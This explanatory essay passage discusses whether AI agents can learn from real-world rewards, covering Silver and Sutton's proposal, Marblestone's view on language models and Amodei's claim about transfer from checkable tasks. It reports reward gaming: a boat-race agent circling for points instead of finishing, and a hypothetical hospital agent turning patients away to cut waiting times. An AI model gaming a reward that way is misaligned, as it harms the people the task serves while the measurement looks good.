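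Silver and Sutton argue in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" that the world is full of measurable rewards, such as profits, exam results and heart rates. An agent helping someone get fitter could learn from their pulse, sleep and daily steps. But a measurement can improve when the thing people care about does not. Transformer describes an early OpenAI experiment in which an agent in a boat race ignored the finish line and circled to collect points. An agent managing a hospital and rewarded for short waiting times might similarly learn to turn patients away.

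Silver and Sutton propose letting users' feedback adjust which measurements count. This could work for a fitness programme, where the user soon notices a bad result, but it might work less well where the harm is delayed or falls on someone else. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that language models may be safer because they pick up an approximation of human values from text. If he is right, models learn from human text both the skills to reach goals and some of the judgement about goals that a simple reward leaves out.

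Amodei proposes a way around the shortage of rewards. He told Patel that training on tasks with checkable answers already improves models substantially on tasks without them. He is very confident about programming, but has a little doubt about planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a discovery as fundamental as CRISPR gene editing. He gave no measurements of the transfer. Sutton doubts that success in mathematics would carry over to learning about the physical world, because mathematics involves working out the consequences of assumptions rather than discovering facts about the world.

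Researchers could test Amodei's claim by training a model only on checkable problems and saving copies along the way. Experts would compare research plans written by the copies, without knowing which copy wrote which plan, and researchers would later carry out a sample of the plans to check the experts' judgments. If the plans kept improving with training, a shortage of natural rewards would matter much less than Sutton and Silver think. If the plans stopped improving while scores in mathematics and programming kept rising, developers would need to find rewards in the world itself.
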